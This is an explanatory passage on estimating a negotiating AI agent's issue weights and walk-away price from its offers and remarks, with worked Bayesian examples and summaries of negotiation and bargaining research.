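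Some recent agents weigh acceptance explicitly. *ASTRA* (Kwon, Hae and colleagues, 2025) describes a negotiator built on GPT-4o that first uses an optimisation program to list good offers. A second model, playing the other side, then rates how acceptable each one is. ASTRA adds that rating to a score for how well the offer fits its current tactic, and proposes the offer with the highest total. When it reached agreement with a standard partner, it earned 24.3 points, compared with 20.8 for a version without this procedure, but it walked away more often (16% of negotiations against 4%).

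Even ASTRA doesn't follow the formula for V exactly, because it adds acceptability to its other score instead of multiplying utility by a probability. It also gave up 2.3 points on average after its partner made a generous move and almost nothing after a greedy one. A target that falls with time would not produce this difference.

The strategic model may assume too much about a language model with no such machinery. In the car negotiations of Cosentino and colleagues, models understood the other side's priorities but still failed to make trades based on them. The researchers also cite work in which leading models formed sophisticated models of their opponents in repeated rock-paper-scissors, so the missing step seems to be turning that understanding into a bargaining plan.

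### Counting what changes

A much simpler method needs no target utility and no β. It treats an issue as important if the agent rarely changes it, and a value as good if the agent often proposes it. *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation* (Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix, 2017) describes the most popular version. All issues start with equal weights, and an issue's weight goes up each time its value stays the same from one offer to the next. To score a value, the program divides the number of times the agent has proposed it by the count for the most frequently proposed value of that issue. If an agent has proposed Dell laptops 20 times, Macs 15 times and HPs 10 times, the scores are 1, 0.75 and 0.5.

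This works poorly with only a few offers. Over the espresso agent's three proposals, the warranty stayed the same twice, and price and delivery once each. If an issue gains 0.1 each time it stays the same, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1, the warranty ends up with 0.38 and the other two with 0.31 each. The correct weights are 0.6 for price and 0.1 for delivery. Under this method, a $200 discount counts the same as a three-week change in delivery.

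Counting does much better when there are hundreds of offers. According to Tunalı and colleagues, it has tended to beat Bayesian methods in practice, partly because it assumes less about the agent's behaviour and partly because it runs faster, which leaves time to try more offers. ChargingBoul also uses counting. Late in a negotiation with an opponent that concedes slowly, it may propose the best package it has received so far, but it first checks that the package isn't too generous to the opponent, and a rough estimate of the opponent's utility is enough for that check.

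Counting can still produce wrong weights over a long negotiation. If an agent repeats the same offer many times, every issue gains equally and all the weights drift towards 1/n, where n is the number of issues. An agent that picks offers at random, or starts trading issues against each other late in the negotiation, also distorts the count. Tunalı and colleagues therefore compare whole blocks of offers, raise an issue's weight only if its values have stayed statistically similar while the agent conceded elsewhere, and make later updates smaller. They tested the original method and the new one in 3,200 negotiations. Across eight scenarios, the average rank correlation between estimated and true weights (1 is a perfect ranking) ranged from 0.21 to 0.59 for the original method and from 0.35 to 0.96 for the new one.

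Neither version produces probabilities. If the estimated warranty weight is 0.38, the output doesn't show whether 0.1 or 0.6 would also fit, or whether the estimate is based on three offers or 3,000.

### Remarks as evidence

The observer can also score an agent's remarks against the candidates. Konishi and colleagues first have a language model reduce each message to a signal with a target and a stance. The target can be an issue, an option within an issue, or a comparison between two issues or two options. The stance is something like "prefer" or "oppose". The language model's job ends there, and a formula turns the signal into a likelihood. If an agent says that issue x is important, then

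P(signal | candidate) = wₓ / Σwᵢ

This is Luce's rule, which divides by a total, as the older variant of the choice model does. The remark "warranty terms matter to us" is three times as probable under a candidate that gives the warranty a weight of 0.3 as under one that gives it 0.1. When a remark compares two issues, the natural version of the rule uses only the weights of those two. Suppose the espresso agent says that price matters more to it than delivery. If their weights are 0.6 and 0.1, the probability of the remark is 0.6/0.7 = 0.86. If they are 0.4 and 0.3, it is 0.57. The remark therefore favours the first candidate by 1.5 to 1. This is weak evidence, which is appropriate because such a remark is easy to make.

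The observer then multiplies the likelihood of the remark by the concession model's likelihood for the offer. This is correct only if the remark and the offer are independent given the utility function. But an agent often writes its message to justify its offer. If it moves to one-week delivery and adds that delivery is flexible, the offer and the remark come from one decision, and multiplying their likelihoods counts that decision twice. Multiplying also overcounts repeated remarks. If the agent says in five successive rounds that price matters more than delivery, the ratio grows from 1.5 to 7.6, although the last four remarks add very little information.

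A seller could also exploit the assumption that remarks are truthful. It could claim to care deeply about the warranty, then "give way" on it in return for a higher price. Konishi and colleagues suggest adding a reliability parameter that depends on how well an agent's words match its offers. In a simple version, the observer might assume that half of all comparisons are sincere and the rest are coin flips. The price remark then has probabilities of 0.68 and 0.54, and the ratio between them falls from 1.5 to 1.3.

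Their test, the six-party negotiation over a sports facility, covered five issues and ran for up to 24 rounds. Only 21 of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to at least five parties including the two with a veto, and only three were acceptable to everyone. GPT-4.1 played all the parties, in 500 negotiations per method. The leading party estimated the scores that each of the other five gave to every option, either by combining offers and remarks, from offers alone, or by asking the language model to guess the scores directly. The mean squared errors were:

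| Party | Offers and remarks | Offers only | Direct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 159 | 112 | 167 |
| Cities | 217 | 232 | 238 |
| Union | 120 | 155 | 185 |
| Government department (DoT) | 99 | 120 | 96 |
| Environmental party (Env) | 201 | 324 | 129 |
| Average | 159 | 189 | 163 |

The combined method was the most accurate for only two of the five parties. Offers alone did better for the mayor, and direct guesses did better for the department and, by a wide margin, for the environmental party. Most of the combined method's improvement over offers alone comes from the environmental party. Without it, the averages would be 149 for the combined method and 155 for offers alone. One possible explanation is that a language model can guess what an environmental group wants from its name and messages, while the group's offers are harder to interpret.

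The effect on the negotiations was also mixed. When all parties used the combined method, 62% of negotiations ended in unanimous agreement, compared with 56% when all used offers alone and 32% when all relied on direct guesses. But agreement among at least five parties, including both veto holders, was slightly more common with offers alone (92%) than with the combined method (89%).

Cui and Lin rely more heavily on the language model. In their camping game, the model rates how well the conversation fits each of the six possible orders of priority. They grade the resulting probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities and the truth, where lower is better. Giving all six orders equal probability scores 0.139. When the model rated the whole conversation up to that point, it scored 0.085. A remark like "that works for us" means little without the offer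 it answers, and when the model rated each remark separately, it did worse than equal probabilities at every setting they tried.

Scoring the whole conversation at every turn counts early remarks repeatedly. Cui and Lin scale the scores down and cap them, and they don't claim that the scores are true likelihoods. Their results still suggest that some explicit structure helps. They also asked a much larger model for the order of priorities five times and used each answer's share of the responses as its probability. This method scored 0.194, which was worse than assuming nothing about the order.

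### Choosing an assumption

The concession model suits agents that follow a fixed schedule towards a deadline, as many rule-based programs do. If the observer has records of earlier negotiations with the same agent, she should estimate the curve and σ from those instead of using 1 − 0.05t. The choice model works best when she knows the agent's options exactly, for instance when she has sent it three packages and asked which it prefers. The agent's answer then doesn't depend on a concession schedule or a hidden limit on what it may offer.

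The strategic model suits agents such as ASTRA, whose designers built in an estimate of whether an offer will be accepted, and any agent whose concessions closely track the buyer's requests. Counting is reasonable for programs that exchange hundreds of offers, when the observer needs only a rough ranking. The observer can also use the agent's remarks to supplement any of the probabilistic models, but should give them less weight than the formula does if the agent could gain by misleading the buyer.

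Often the observer won't know which of these assumptions fits. She can then treat the behavioural assumption as another unknown and pair every candidate utility function with every assumption. Hindriks and Tykhonov do something similar when they allow for a range of concession tactics. For the espresso agent's second offer, giving the three probabilistic models equal prior weight produces an average probability of 0.50 if delivery has a weight of 0.1 and 0.21 if it has a weight of 0.3. A buyer who started out undecided between the two weights would now assign a 70% probability to 0.1, the correct one. With the original concession formula and σ = 0.1, she would have assigned it 95%. The lower figure is better justified after a single offer, unless she has good evidence that the agent follows a schedule.

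## A worked estimate from three offers

The café owner now wants an oven, and a different supplier has put an AI agent in charge of selling it. The price (P) can lie between $4,000 and $5,000, delivery (D) can take one to five weeks, and the warranty (W) can run from nothing to 60 months. She is confident about the value shapes, since this seller wants a high price, a late delivery and a short warranty, and she treats each as a straight line. Only the weights are unknown. The agent makes three offers:

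| Offer | Price | Delivery | Warranty | Value to the seller on P, D, W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,000 | 5 weeks | none | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | $5,000 | 5 weeks | 30 months | 1, 1, 0.5 |
| 3 | $5,000 | 4 weeks | 45 months | 1, 0.75, 0.25 |

Her candidates are the six possible rankings of the issues, with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 from the ranking formula. PDW is the ranking with price first, delivery second and warranty last. Each ranking starts with a probability of 1/6. She computes the likelihood with the concession model, using σ = 0.1 and targets of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, so she expects the agent to give up 0.1 per offer.

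### From offers to probabilities

The first offer is the agent's best package, which has a utility of 1 under every ranking, so the probability of each of the six candidate rankings stays at 1/6.

For the other two offers she computes the utility under each ranking and scores its distance from the target. Under PWD, for instance, the third offer is worth

1/2 × 1 + 1/6 × 0.75 + 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.708

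and its score is exp(−(0.708 − 0.8)² / (2 × 0.1²)) = 0.657. She can leave out the constant in front of the normal curve because it is the same for every candidate. (If she were also comparing different values of σ, she would have to keep it.) Multiplying the two scores and dividing by the total of the products, 2.595, gives the posterior. The figures here and below come from unrounded values, so a reader who starts from the rounded ones may be off by one in the last digit.

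| Ranking | Weights of P, D, W | Utility of offer 2 | Score | Utility of offer 3 | Score | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDW | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 0.917 | 0.986 | 0.792 | 0.997 | 0.983 | 0.379 |
| DPW | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 0.917 | 0.986 | 0.750 | 0.882 | 0.870 | 0.335 |
| PWD | 1/2, 1/6, 1/3 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.708 | 0.657 | 0.526 | 0.203 |
| DWP | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.625 | 0.216 | 0.173 | 0.067 |
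| WPD | 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 | 0.750 | 0.325 | 0.583 | 0.096 | 0.031 | 0.012 |
| WDP | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 0.750 | 0.325 | 0.542 | 0.036 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

Warranty is the least important issue under PDW and DPW, whose combined probability is now 0.71, up from 0.33 at the start and 0.47 after the second offer. Averaged over the posterior, the weights are 0.42 for price, 0.36 for delivery and 0.22 for warranty.

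The order of price and delivery is still uncertain, since the probability that price outranks delivery is only 0.59. The agent has never moved on price, so the price weight can only be calculated as the remainder after the other two weights. The agent has moved on delivery only once, by a quarter of its range. Swapping price and delivery at the top of the ranking therefore changes the utility of the third offer by only 0.04, well within the spread of 0.1 that the buyer allows.

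All of this fits in a small spreadsheet, which probably works better than asking a chatbot for a running guess. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 language models bargained over a price against a simulated partner and reported their estimates of the partner's limit, urgency and stance each round. Among the leading models, the errors in these estimates stayed flat or grew over ten rounds.

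### What a counter-offer would be worth to the seller

The buyer is considering a counter-offer of $4,600, delivery in five weeks and a 48-month warranty. Its values to the seller are 0.6, 1 and 0.2. Under each ranking it is worth:

| Ranking | Posterior | Utility of the counter-offer |
|---|---|---|
| PDW | 0.379 | 0.667 |
| DPW | 0.335 | 0.733 |
| PWD | 0.203 | 0.533 |
| DWP | 0.067 | 0.667 |
| WPD | 0.012 | 0.467 |
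| WDP | 0.004 | 0.533 |

The mean utility across the candidates is 0.66, with a range from 0.47 to 0.73. Using the mean weights gives the same mean (0.6 × 0.42 + 1 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.22), because utility is a weighted sum.

The mean isn't enough to predict the agent's reply, though. Baarslag and colleagues report that negotiating programs commonly default to accepting an offer if it is worth more to them than the one they are about to send. On the buyer's schedule, the agent's next offer would aim for 0.7. The package's mean value of 0.66 is below that, but the agent would accept if DPW is true, which has a probability of 0.34. A buyer who looked only at the mean would put the chance of acceptance at zero.

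### Changing the assumptions

The buyer chose σ and the pace of concession herself. The next table repeats the calculation with other choices:

| σ | Utility given up per offer | Warranty least important | Warranty most important | Mean value of the counter-offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.95 | below 0.001 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
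| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

Changing σ makes the buyer more or less sure of the same conclusion. At σ = 0.05, the same three offers would make her 95% confident that warranty matters least. Konishi and colleagues used a σ of 1.0, which is so wide on a 0-to-1 utility scale that the three offers would only raise the probability from 0.33 to 0.34.

The assumed pace of concession can reverse the conclusion. If the targets fall twice as fast, to 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the probability that warranty is the least important issue drops from 0.71 to 0.07, and the probability that it is the most important becomes 0.49. A smaller σ widens the gap between the two paces. At σ = 0.05, the probability that warranty is least important is 0.95 with the slower pace and less than 0.001 with the faster one, so a buyer can be nearly certain either way, depending on the pace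 she assumes.

The faster pace also changes the prediction about her counter-offer. The counter-offer's estimated value to the seller falls from 0.66 to 0.57, but the agent becomes more likely to accept it, because the agent's next target would be 0.4 and the counter-offer exceeds that under all six rankings. The agent would then refuse only if its walk-away value were higher than the counter-offer's value.

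### Why the pace matters so much

By the third offer, the agent has given up a quarter of the delivery range and three quarters of the warranty range. The utility this costs it depends on the weights:

utility given up = 0.25 × (weight of D) + 0.75 × (weight of W)

This comes to 0.21 under PDW, 0.25 under DPW, 0.29 under PWD, 0.38 under DWP, 0.42 under WPD and 0.46 under WDP. A buyer who assumes a total loss of 0.2 will favour the rankings at the start of that list, and one who assumes 0.4 will favour those near the end. The agent conceded mostly on warranty, so a large loss implies that it values warranty highly.

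The dependence is even plainer without the ranking formula. Let c be the utility the agent gives up with each new offer. The second offer lowers only the warranty, by half its range, so it hits its target exactly when the warranty weight is 2c. Putting that into the third offer gives a delivery weight of 2c as well, which leaves 1 − 4c for price:

| Assumed loss per offer (c) | Price | Delivery | Warranty |
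|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each row fits the three offers perfectly, so the buyer can't tell from the offers alone which row is right. Existing theory covers this kind of ambiguity.

The table also gives some reason to doubt the figure of 0.71. With c = 0.1, the best-fitting weights for delivery and warranty are equal, and price is far ahead of both. None of the six rankings allows this. The nearest ones put either delivery or warranty last, and the scores happen to favour putting warranty last. Some of the buyer's confidence that warranty ranks below delivery therefore comes from her list of candidate rankings.

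### Averaging over two speeds

If the buyer doesn't know the pace, she can treat it as another unknown. She pairs each ranking with each of the two speeds, 0.1 and 0.2 per offer, and gives all 12 combinations a prior of 1/12. Then she scores every combination as before and divides by the total over all 12:

| Ranking | Slower (0.1 per offer) | Faster (0.2 per offer) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDW | 0.167 | 0.014 | 0.180 |
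| DPW | 0.148 | 0.028 | 0.175 |
| PWD | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.178 |
| DWP | 0.029 | 0.155 | 0.185 |
| WPD | 0.005 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| WDP | 0.002 | 0.126 | 0.128 |
| Total | 0.440 | 0.560 | 1 |

The probabilities in the last column are close to the 0.167 she started with for every ranking. The probability that warranty is least important is now 0.36, against 0.33 before any offers, and the mean weights are 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. When she accounts for not knowing which of these two speeds is right, she learns almost nothing about the agent's priorities from three offers.

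Bayes' rule also updates the probabilities of the two speeds. Here it raises the probability of the faster one from 0.50 to 0.56, because more of the rankings fit it reasonably well. She should therefore weight the two earlier answers, 0.71 and 0.07, by these probabilities rather than take their midpoint, 0.39. With three offers the difference is small, but over a longer negotiation one speed could fit much better than the other, and the average would then be close to that speed's answer.

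Hindriks and Tykhonov suggest that if an observer's probabilities stay roughly uniform, she should conclude that she isn't learning from the bids. This happens when the agent bids almost at random. She might then hold firm and wait for an acceptable offer. But the oven seller's bids are orderly, and the 12 combinations still contain useful information that isn't visible in the last column. If the buyer finds out that the agent concedes slowly, she can go straight to 0.71.

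### Finding out the speed

Suppose the buyer concludes from records of earlier negotiations that the slower pace has a probability of 0.9. Repeating the calculation with that prior gives a probability of 0.88 for the slower pace and 0.63 for warranty being the least important issue, so even imperfect knowledge of the pace recovers most of the original conclusion.

There is some evidence that such records carry over from one negotiation to the next. Zhang and colleagues sorted their models by how their offers moved over time and found five styles, including "anchor-and-hold" and "anchor-and-concede". No model switched style across six versions of the simulated partner, which varied in responsiveness and hostility. The differences between models were much larger than those within a model.

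In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between five leading models across 15,000 price negotiations. The most successful model opened far from its limit and then conceded enough to close the deal, while a cautious model that conceded readily got the smallest share of the gains as a buyer. The stronger models scaled their behaviour to the value of the item. A buyer facing a strong model could therefore perhaps measure how fast it concedes on a $500 purchase and apply that pace, as a share of the price range, to a $5,000 one, provided the supplier hasn't changed the agent. Both experiments covered only price, so neither shows how a model spreads its concessions over several issues.

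The common assumption that agents concede most on what they value least can also settle the matter. The concession model doesn't include this assumption, because its likelihood depends only on the total utility given up. Baarslag and colleagues describe a method that sets each issue's weight at 1 minus the share conceded on it. A rule of this kind, applied to the whole movement from the first offer to the third, gives weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.25, or 0.50, 0.38 and 0.13 after rescaling. These weights follow the PDW order, and the rule needs no assumption about speed.

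Language models may not concede so sensibly. Cosentino and colleagues drew the buyer's and seller's weights at random and independently in their car negotiations. When the two sides wanted different options for the vehicle model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer still got its preferred option in 63 to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return. The oven buyer should therefore treat a concession on warranty as weaker evidence than the rule implies.

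A third option is to assume less. Chang and Fujita (2023), in *A Scalable Opponent Model Using Bayesian Learning for Automated Bilateral Multi-issue Negotiation*, replaced the fixed targets with the assumption that the agent tends to concede over time. A candidate loses probability only if the latest offer would be better for the agent than the one before. They compared this with the faster, factored version of Hindriks and Tykhonov's method on recorded sequences of 5,000 bids, and measured the correlation between estimated and true utilities:

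| How the agent concedes | Fixed targets | "Tends to concede" |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast at the start | −0.30 | 0.78 |
| At a steady pace | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Mostly near the end | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Steadily, but opening at 0.7 instead of 1 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

The negative figure in the top row reflects the oven buyer's problem on a larger scale. On that schedule, the agent's target falls to 0.57 after the first of 5,000 rounds, so an observer who expects a gentle decline makes estimates that tend to run opposite to the truth. The bottom row shows that the assumed starting point also matters. The first offer was easy to interpret because the agent was assumed to open by asking for its best package, so the same reading fails for an agent that opens by asking for less.

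However, the weaker assumption doesn't help the buyer choose between the six rankings for the oven. Each of the agent's offers was at least as bad for it as the previous one on every issue, so its utility fell under all six rankings, and each keeps a probability of 1/6. Chang and Fujita had thousands of bids, many of which were presumably better for the bidder on one issue and worse on another. One such offer would help here. If the agent's fourth proposal cut the warranty from 45 months to 15 and the delivery time from four weeks to two, its utility would rise under the three rankings that put warranty above delivery and fall under the other three. The buyer could then shift probability towards the rankings that put delivery above warranty, without knowing how fast the agent concedes.

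## Estimating a walk-away price from price offers

Many negotiations are about price alone, so there are no weights to estimate, and the buyer mainly wants to know the lowest price the seller's agent will accept. Suppose the café owner wants a used coffee grinder, and the seller's AI agent asks for $1,000, then $900, then $820. The café owner doesn't know the agent's walk-away price, r, or how fast it concedes. These are hard to separate because an agent may make a small price cut either because it is close to its limit or because it concedes slowly.

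### Following the price cuts

A simple model of pace has the seller close the same fraction, λ, of the gap between its current price p and its limit in every round:

next price = p − λ(p − r)

The simulated bargainers that Zhang and colleagues built for TERMS-Bench concede by a rule of this kind, with some random noise.

Call the opening price p₁ and the first two price cuts d₁ and d₂. The first cut is d₁ = λ(p₁ − r). It leaves a gap 1 − λ times as large, so the second cut is d₂ = (1 − λ)d₁. The ratio of the cuts therefore gives the pace, λ = 1 − d₂/d₁, and substituting that into the first equation gives the limit:

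r = p₁ − d₁² / (d₁ − d₂)

The grinder agent's cuts are $100 and $80, so λ is 0.2 and r is 1,000 − 10,000/20 = $500. (For an agent that is buying, d₁ and d₂ are price increases and the minus sign after p₁ becomes a plus.)

The formula divides by the difference between the two cuts, which is usually small. A slightly different third offer would have changed the answer completely:

| Third offer | Implied λ | Implied limit |
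|---|---|---|
| $810 | 0.10 | $0 |
| $815 | 0.15 | $333 |
| $820 | 0.20 | $500 |
| $825 | 0.25 | $600 |
| $830 | 0.30 | $667 |

An agent that rounds to the nearest $10 would ask for $820 whether its rule produced $815 or $825. Even if only the third offer was rounded, the limit could therefore be anywhere between $333 and $600.

In general, a small change in the third offer moves the estimate by about 1/λ² times as much. This multiplier is 100 at λ = 0.1, 25 at λ = 0.2 and 4 at λ = 0.5, so the limit is harder to estimate when an agent concedes slowly. In the price negotiations run by Bergemann and colleagues, who knew the true limits, the sellers' average λ ranged from about 0.43 to 0.55, depending on the model. Those values give a multiplier of only 3 to 5. But the averages cover only negotiations that ended in a valid deal, and they don't show whether λ changed from round to round.

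If the buyer already knows the pace λ, she needs only one price cut, since r = p₁ − d₁/λ. For example, if λ was always between 0.18 and 0.22 in her earlier negotiations with this agent, she can estimate from the first cut that the limit is between $444 and $545. She can calculate λ for those earlier negotiations from the ratio of successive cuts, even if she never learned the limits.

The formula works only if the cuts shrink. Two cuts of $100 make it divide by zero, and a cut of $50 followed by one of $80 gives a limit of $1,083, above the opening price. An agent that saves its concessions for the end, as ChargingBoul does, will often cause these errors.

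### Weighing several limits

A Bayesian version shows how much uncertainty remains after the three offers. The buyer considers limits of $400, $500, $600 and $700 and λ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and gives the 12 combinations equal priors. For each combination, she predicts the second offer from the first and the third from the second. She assumes actual offers vary around these predictions with a standard deviation of $15.

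With a limit of $600 and λ = 0.3, for example, the predictions are $880 and $810. The agent actually asked for $900 and $820, so the errors are 20 and 10, and the score is

exp(−(20² + 10²) / (2 × 15²)) = 0.329

Adding up the scores for each limit and dividing by the grand total of 2.001 gives the posterior:

| Limit | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | Total | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0.004 | 0.169 | 0.000 | 0.173 | 0.09 |
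| $500 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.50 |
| $600 | 0.000 | 0.169 | 0.329 | 0.498 | 0.25 |
| $700 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.329 | 0.330 | 0.16 |

The most probable limit is $500, the same as the formula's answer, but it has only about a 50% chance of being correct. There is a 41% chance that the agent won't go below $600.

The posterior also depends on the standard deviation of the noise. At $5, the probability that the limit is $500 rises above 0.999. At $30, that probability falls to 0.27, and $600 becomes the most probable limit at 0.32.

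The slow pace looks ruled out in the table only because the list of limits stops at $400. If the buyer adds $0, $100, $200 and $300, the slow pace fits the offers well again. The probability of a limit below $400 is then 0.50, and the probability of $500 drops to 0.25. From the offers alone, she can't rule out that the seller would accept almost nothing for the grinder. She has to set the lower end of the list from other evidence, such as what a dealer would pay for the grinder.

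A fourth offer may still leave her unsure of the limit. Suppose the agent next asks for $756, exactly what a limit of $500 and λ = 0.2 predict. With the original four limits, the probability of $500 rises to 0.66, but that of $600 stays at 0.26, because a limit of $600 with λ = 0.3 predicts almost the same price, $754.

### Where the offers are heading

The formula estimates the price at which the agent would stop making cuts, which is its real limit only if the agent bases its cuts on that limit. A seller that asks for $1,000, then $900, then $850 appears to be heading for $800, even if it would accept $500. Bergemann and colleagues recommended this kind of signalling in their agents' system prompt, which suggested "tapered movements to signal limits". A seller gains by tapering towards a price above its real limit, so an estimate based on such a seller's offers is more likely to be too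 high than too low.

The agent may also be basing its prices on the buyer's offers. In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021) studied seven real-world settings, including used cars, injury claims and rickshaw rides, and found that bargainers in all of them favoured offers halfway between the two most recent ones. Suppose the grinder agent does this and the buyer offers $600 twice. The agent goes from $1,000 to $800 and then to $700, and the formula gives a limit of $600, which is the buyer's own offer. If she raises her second offer to $700, the agent's third price is $750 and the estimated limit becomes $733, so the estimate changes with her offers and does not reflect the agent's real limit.

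NBER's *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining* (2020) describes a related pattern on eBay called "reciprocal gradualism", in which bargainers respond to each other's concessions in kind. A buyer should therefore check whether the agent's prices fall near the midpoints between the two sides' offers before she uses them to estimate how fast it concedes. If they do, she can infer very little about its walk-away price, because the prices mostly reflect its habit of splitting the difference.

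### Bounds that need no model of pace

Some limits can be inferred however fast the agent concedes. If a selling agent never proposes or accepts a losing deal, its limit is at most the lowest price it has asked for or accepted, so the grinder agent's limit is at most $820. If the agent then accepts $580, its limit is at most $580, which is learned too late for this purchase but is useful for the next one. A buying agent's limit is at least the highest price it has offered or accepted.

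These bounds hold only if price is the only thing at stake. A seller might offer the grinder below cost because it expects to sell a service contract as well. The price must also be a binding offer. Bergemann and colleagues point out that a price mentioned in free conversation may instead be a hypothetical or a reference to the market, so they made their agents submit offers through a separate command.

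Language models sometimes break the bounds by mistake. In 200 of the 600 product listings in the same experiments, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so any deal meant a loss for someone. Depending on the model, sellers accepted a losing deal in 0 to 2.3% of these negotiations, and buyers in at most 0.4%. But the rate depended heavily on the opponent. Against OpenAI's o3, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. Newer models seem to do better. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 12 of 13 models never agreed to a deal when none could benefit both sides.

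Training can make losing deals more or less common. In tests by Bergemann and colleagues, a small open model, Qwen3-8B, made losing deals as a seller in 4% of the hopeless negotiations. Training it to imitate a stronger model's negotiations cut the rate to 0.5% or less, but further training by trial and error raised it to between 4% and 6.5%. The scoring gave a losing deal the same zero for profit as walking away, so this training did little to discourage losing deals.

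For this reason, the buyer shouldn't set the probability of a limit above an accepted price to exactly zero. Suppose the grinder agent accepts $580, and the buyer thinks it would accept that price a tenth as often if it meant a loss. The combined probability of the $600 and $700 limits then falls from 0.41 to 0.07.

Refusals are much harder to interpret, because an agent may refuse a price above its limit in the hope of getting more. Suppose the agent's limit is $500, the buyer offers $600, and the agent insists on $820. Accepting would earn the agent $100 above its limit, while selling at $820 would earn it $320 above. Even if the agent would lose the sale whenever the buyer refused, insisting would have a higher expected gain as long as the agent put the chance of her accepting above about 31% (100/320). If the agent can return to $600 later, an even smaller chance is enough.

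In *Inferring implicit preferences from negotiation actions*, Restificar and Haddawy treat every counter-offer as a gamble of this kind. In their example, a seller asks for $57 and the buyer insists on $54. The buyer evidently prefers the gamble on $54 to a guaranteed purchase at $57. Some guaranteed price between $54 and $57 would therefore be as good to him as the gamble, but his walk-away price could still be $60 or $80.

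A refusal puts a lower bound on a seller's limit only if the agent never turns down a profitable price to hold out for a better one. This assumption is most plausible when a refusal ends the negotiation. Even then, the agent may expect the buyer to come back with more, or may want a reputation for firmness. Another buyer might also be willing to pay $650 next week. If so, the agent's limit today is about $650, even if the grinder cost the seller $300. The refusal then puts a lower bound on the price the agent will take now, but not on the seller's cost.

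### What bargaining records reveal

Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, used these bounds to study 12,012 eBay negotiations over 36 products from 2012 and 2013. For each seller, the lowest price the seller proposed or accepted is an upper bound on the limit. If the seller ended the negotiation by refusing an offer, that offer is a lower bound. Otherwise, the lower bound is zero. Freyberger and Larsen don't count a counter-offer as a refusal, for the reason Restificar and Haddawy give.

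The resulting bounds are wide. In failed negotiations, the buyer's best offer averaged 64% of the list price and the seller's lowest price averaged 98%. For a $1,000 item, if the seller refused a typical final offer, the seller's walk-away price would therefore be between $640 and $980.

Combining data from many sellers doesn't narrow the estimates much. Freyberger and Larsen estimated upper and lower bounds on the share of sellers whose walk-away price is below any given price. The average gap between the bounds was 0.415, so at a certain price the records might show only that between 30% and 71% of sellers would accept it. For buyers, the average gap was 0.428.

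Stronger assumptions can narrow the gap, but the data contradicted the assumption that a seller with a higher opening price always has a higher limit. Suppose one seller lists a phone at $300 and accepts $200, while another lists the same model at $280 and walks away from $220. The second seller opened lower but has the higher limit. Freyberger and Larsen found such conflicts for all 36 products. One reason may be details missing from the records, such as a cracked screen. The data were consistent with the weaker assumption that higher opening prices tend to go with higher limits, but it reduced the average gap only from 0.415 to 0.412. Adding the assumption that sellers with higher limits tend to receive higher first offers reduced it to 0.368.

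An AI agent's opening price may be an unreliable guide to its limit. In the experiments of Bergemann and colleagues, o3 opened at 3.04 times its limit on average, and the other four models at 1.97 to 2.14 times. These ratios would put the grinder seller's limit at about $330 if the seller were o3 and $470 to $510 if it were one of the others. But the researchers had set every seller's limit at 60 to 90% of the item's lowest historical price, and the agents could look up the price history. The ratios may therefore reflect how the experiment set the limits more than how the models choose an opening price.

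A failed negotiation doesn't prove that the seller's limit was above the buyer's. Under Freyberger and Larsen's preferred assumptions, for the median product, at least 37% of the negotiations in which the buyer valued the item more than the seller did ended without a deal. If the grinder agent walks away from $600 and the buyer would have paid $750, she can conclude at most that its limit is above $600.

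In *Inferring Private Valuations from Behavioral Data in Bilateral Sequential Bargaining* (2023), Cui and Yu estimate a limit for each individual seller. They start from the same kind of bounds and combine them across all of a seller's negotiations over an item, assuming that the limit stays the same. They then train a neural network to predict a seller's next move from the limit and the prices so far. The training rewards correct predictions and limits that fall within the bounds. Finally, they use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible limit from the seller's actual moves. They group sellers who behave similarly and train a separate network for each group. The method doesn't assume that anyone bargains optimally.

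They first tested it on simulated bargaining, where they knew the true limits. Each of two datasets had 900 sellers, about 120,000 negotiations and limits from 10 to 98:

| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error (square root) |
|---|---|---|
| Random value within the bounds | 67–70 | 8.2–8.4 |
| Midpoint of the bounds | 41–43 | 6.4–6.5 |
| Cui and Yu's method | 13–15 | 3.6–3.8 |

The other learning methods in the comparison had errors of at least 72.5, which is worse than taking the midpoint. A buyer who doesn't trust her model of the agent's behaviour might therefore do better using the midpoint.

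The second test used 358,641 real eBay negotiations by 32,099 sellers. Nobody knows the sellers' true limits, but some had secretly told eBay to accept any offer above one price and decline any below another. Cui and Yu's estimates fell between these two prices 77.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the midpoint. Their estimates also fell within the bounds from the sellers' behaviour 89.0% of the time, so about one estimate in nine contradicted the assumption behind the method.

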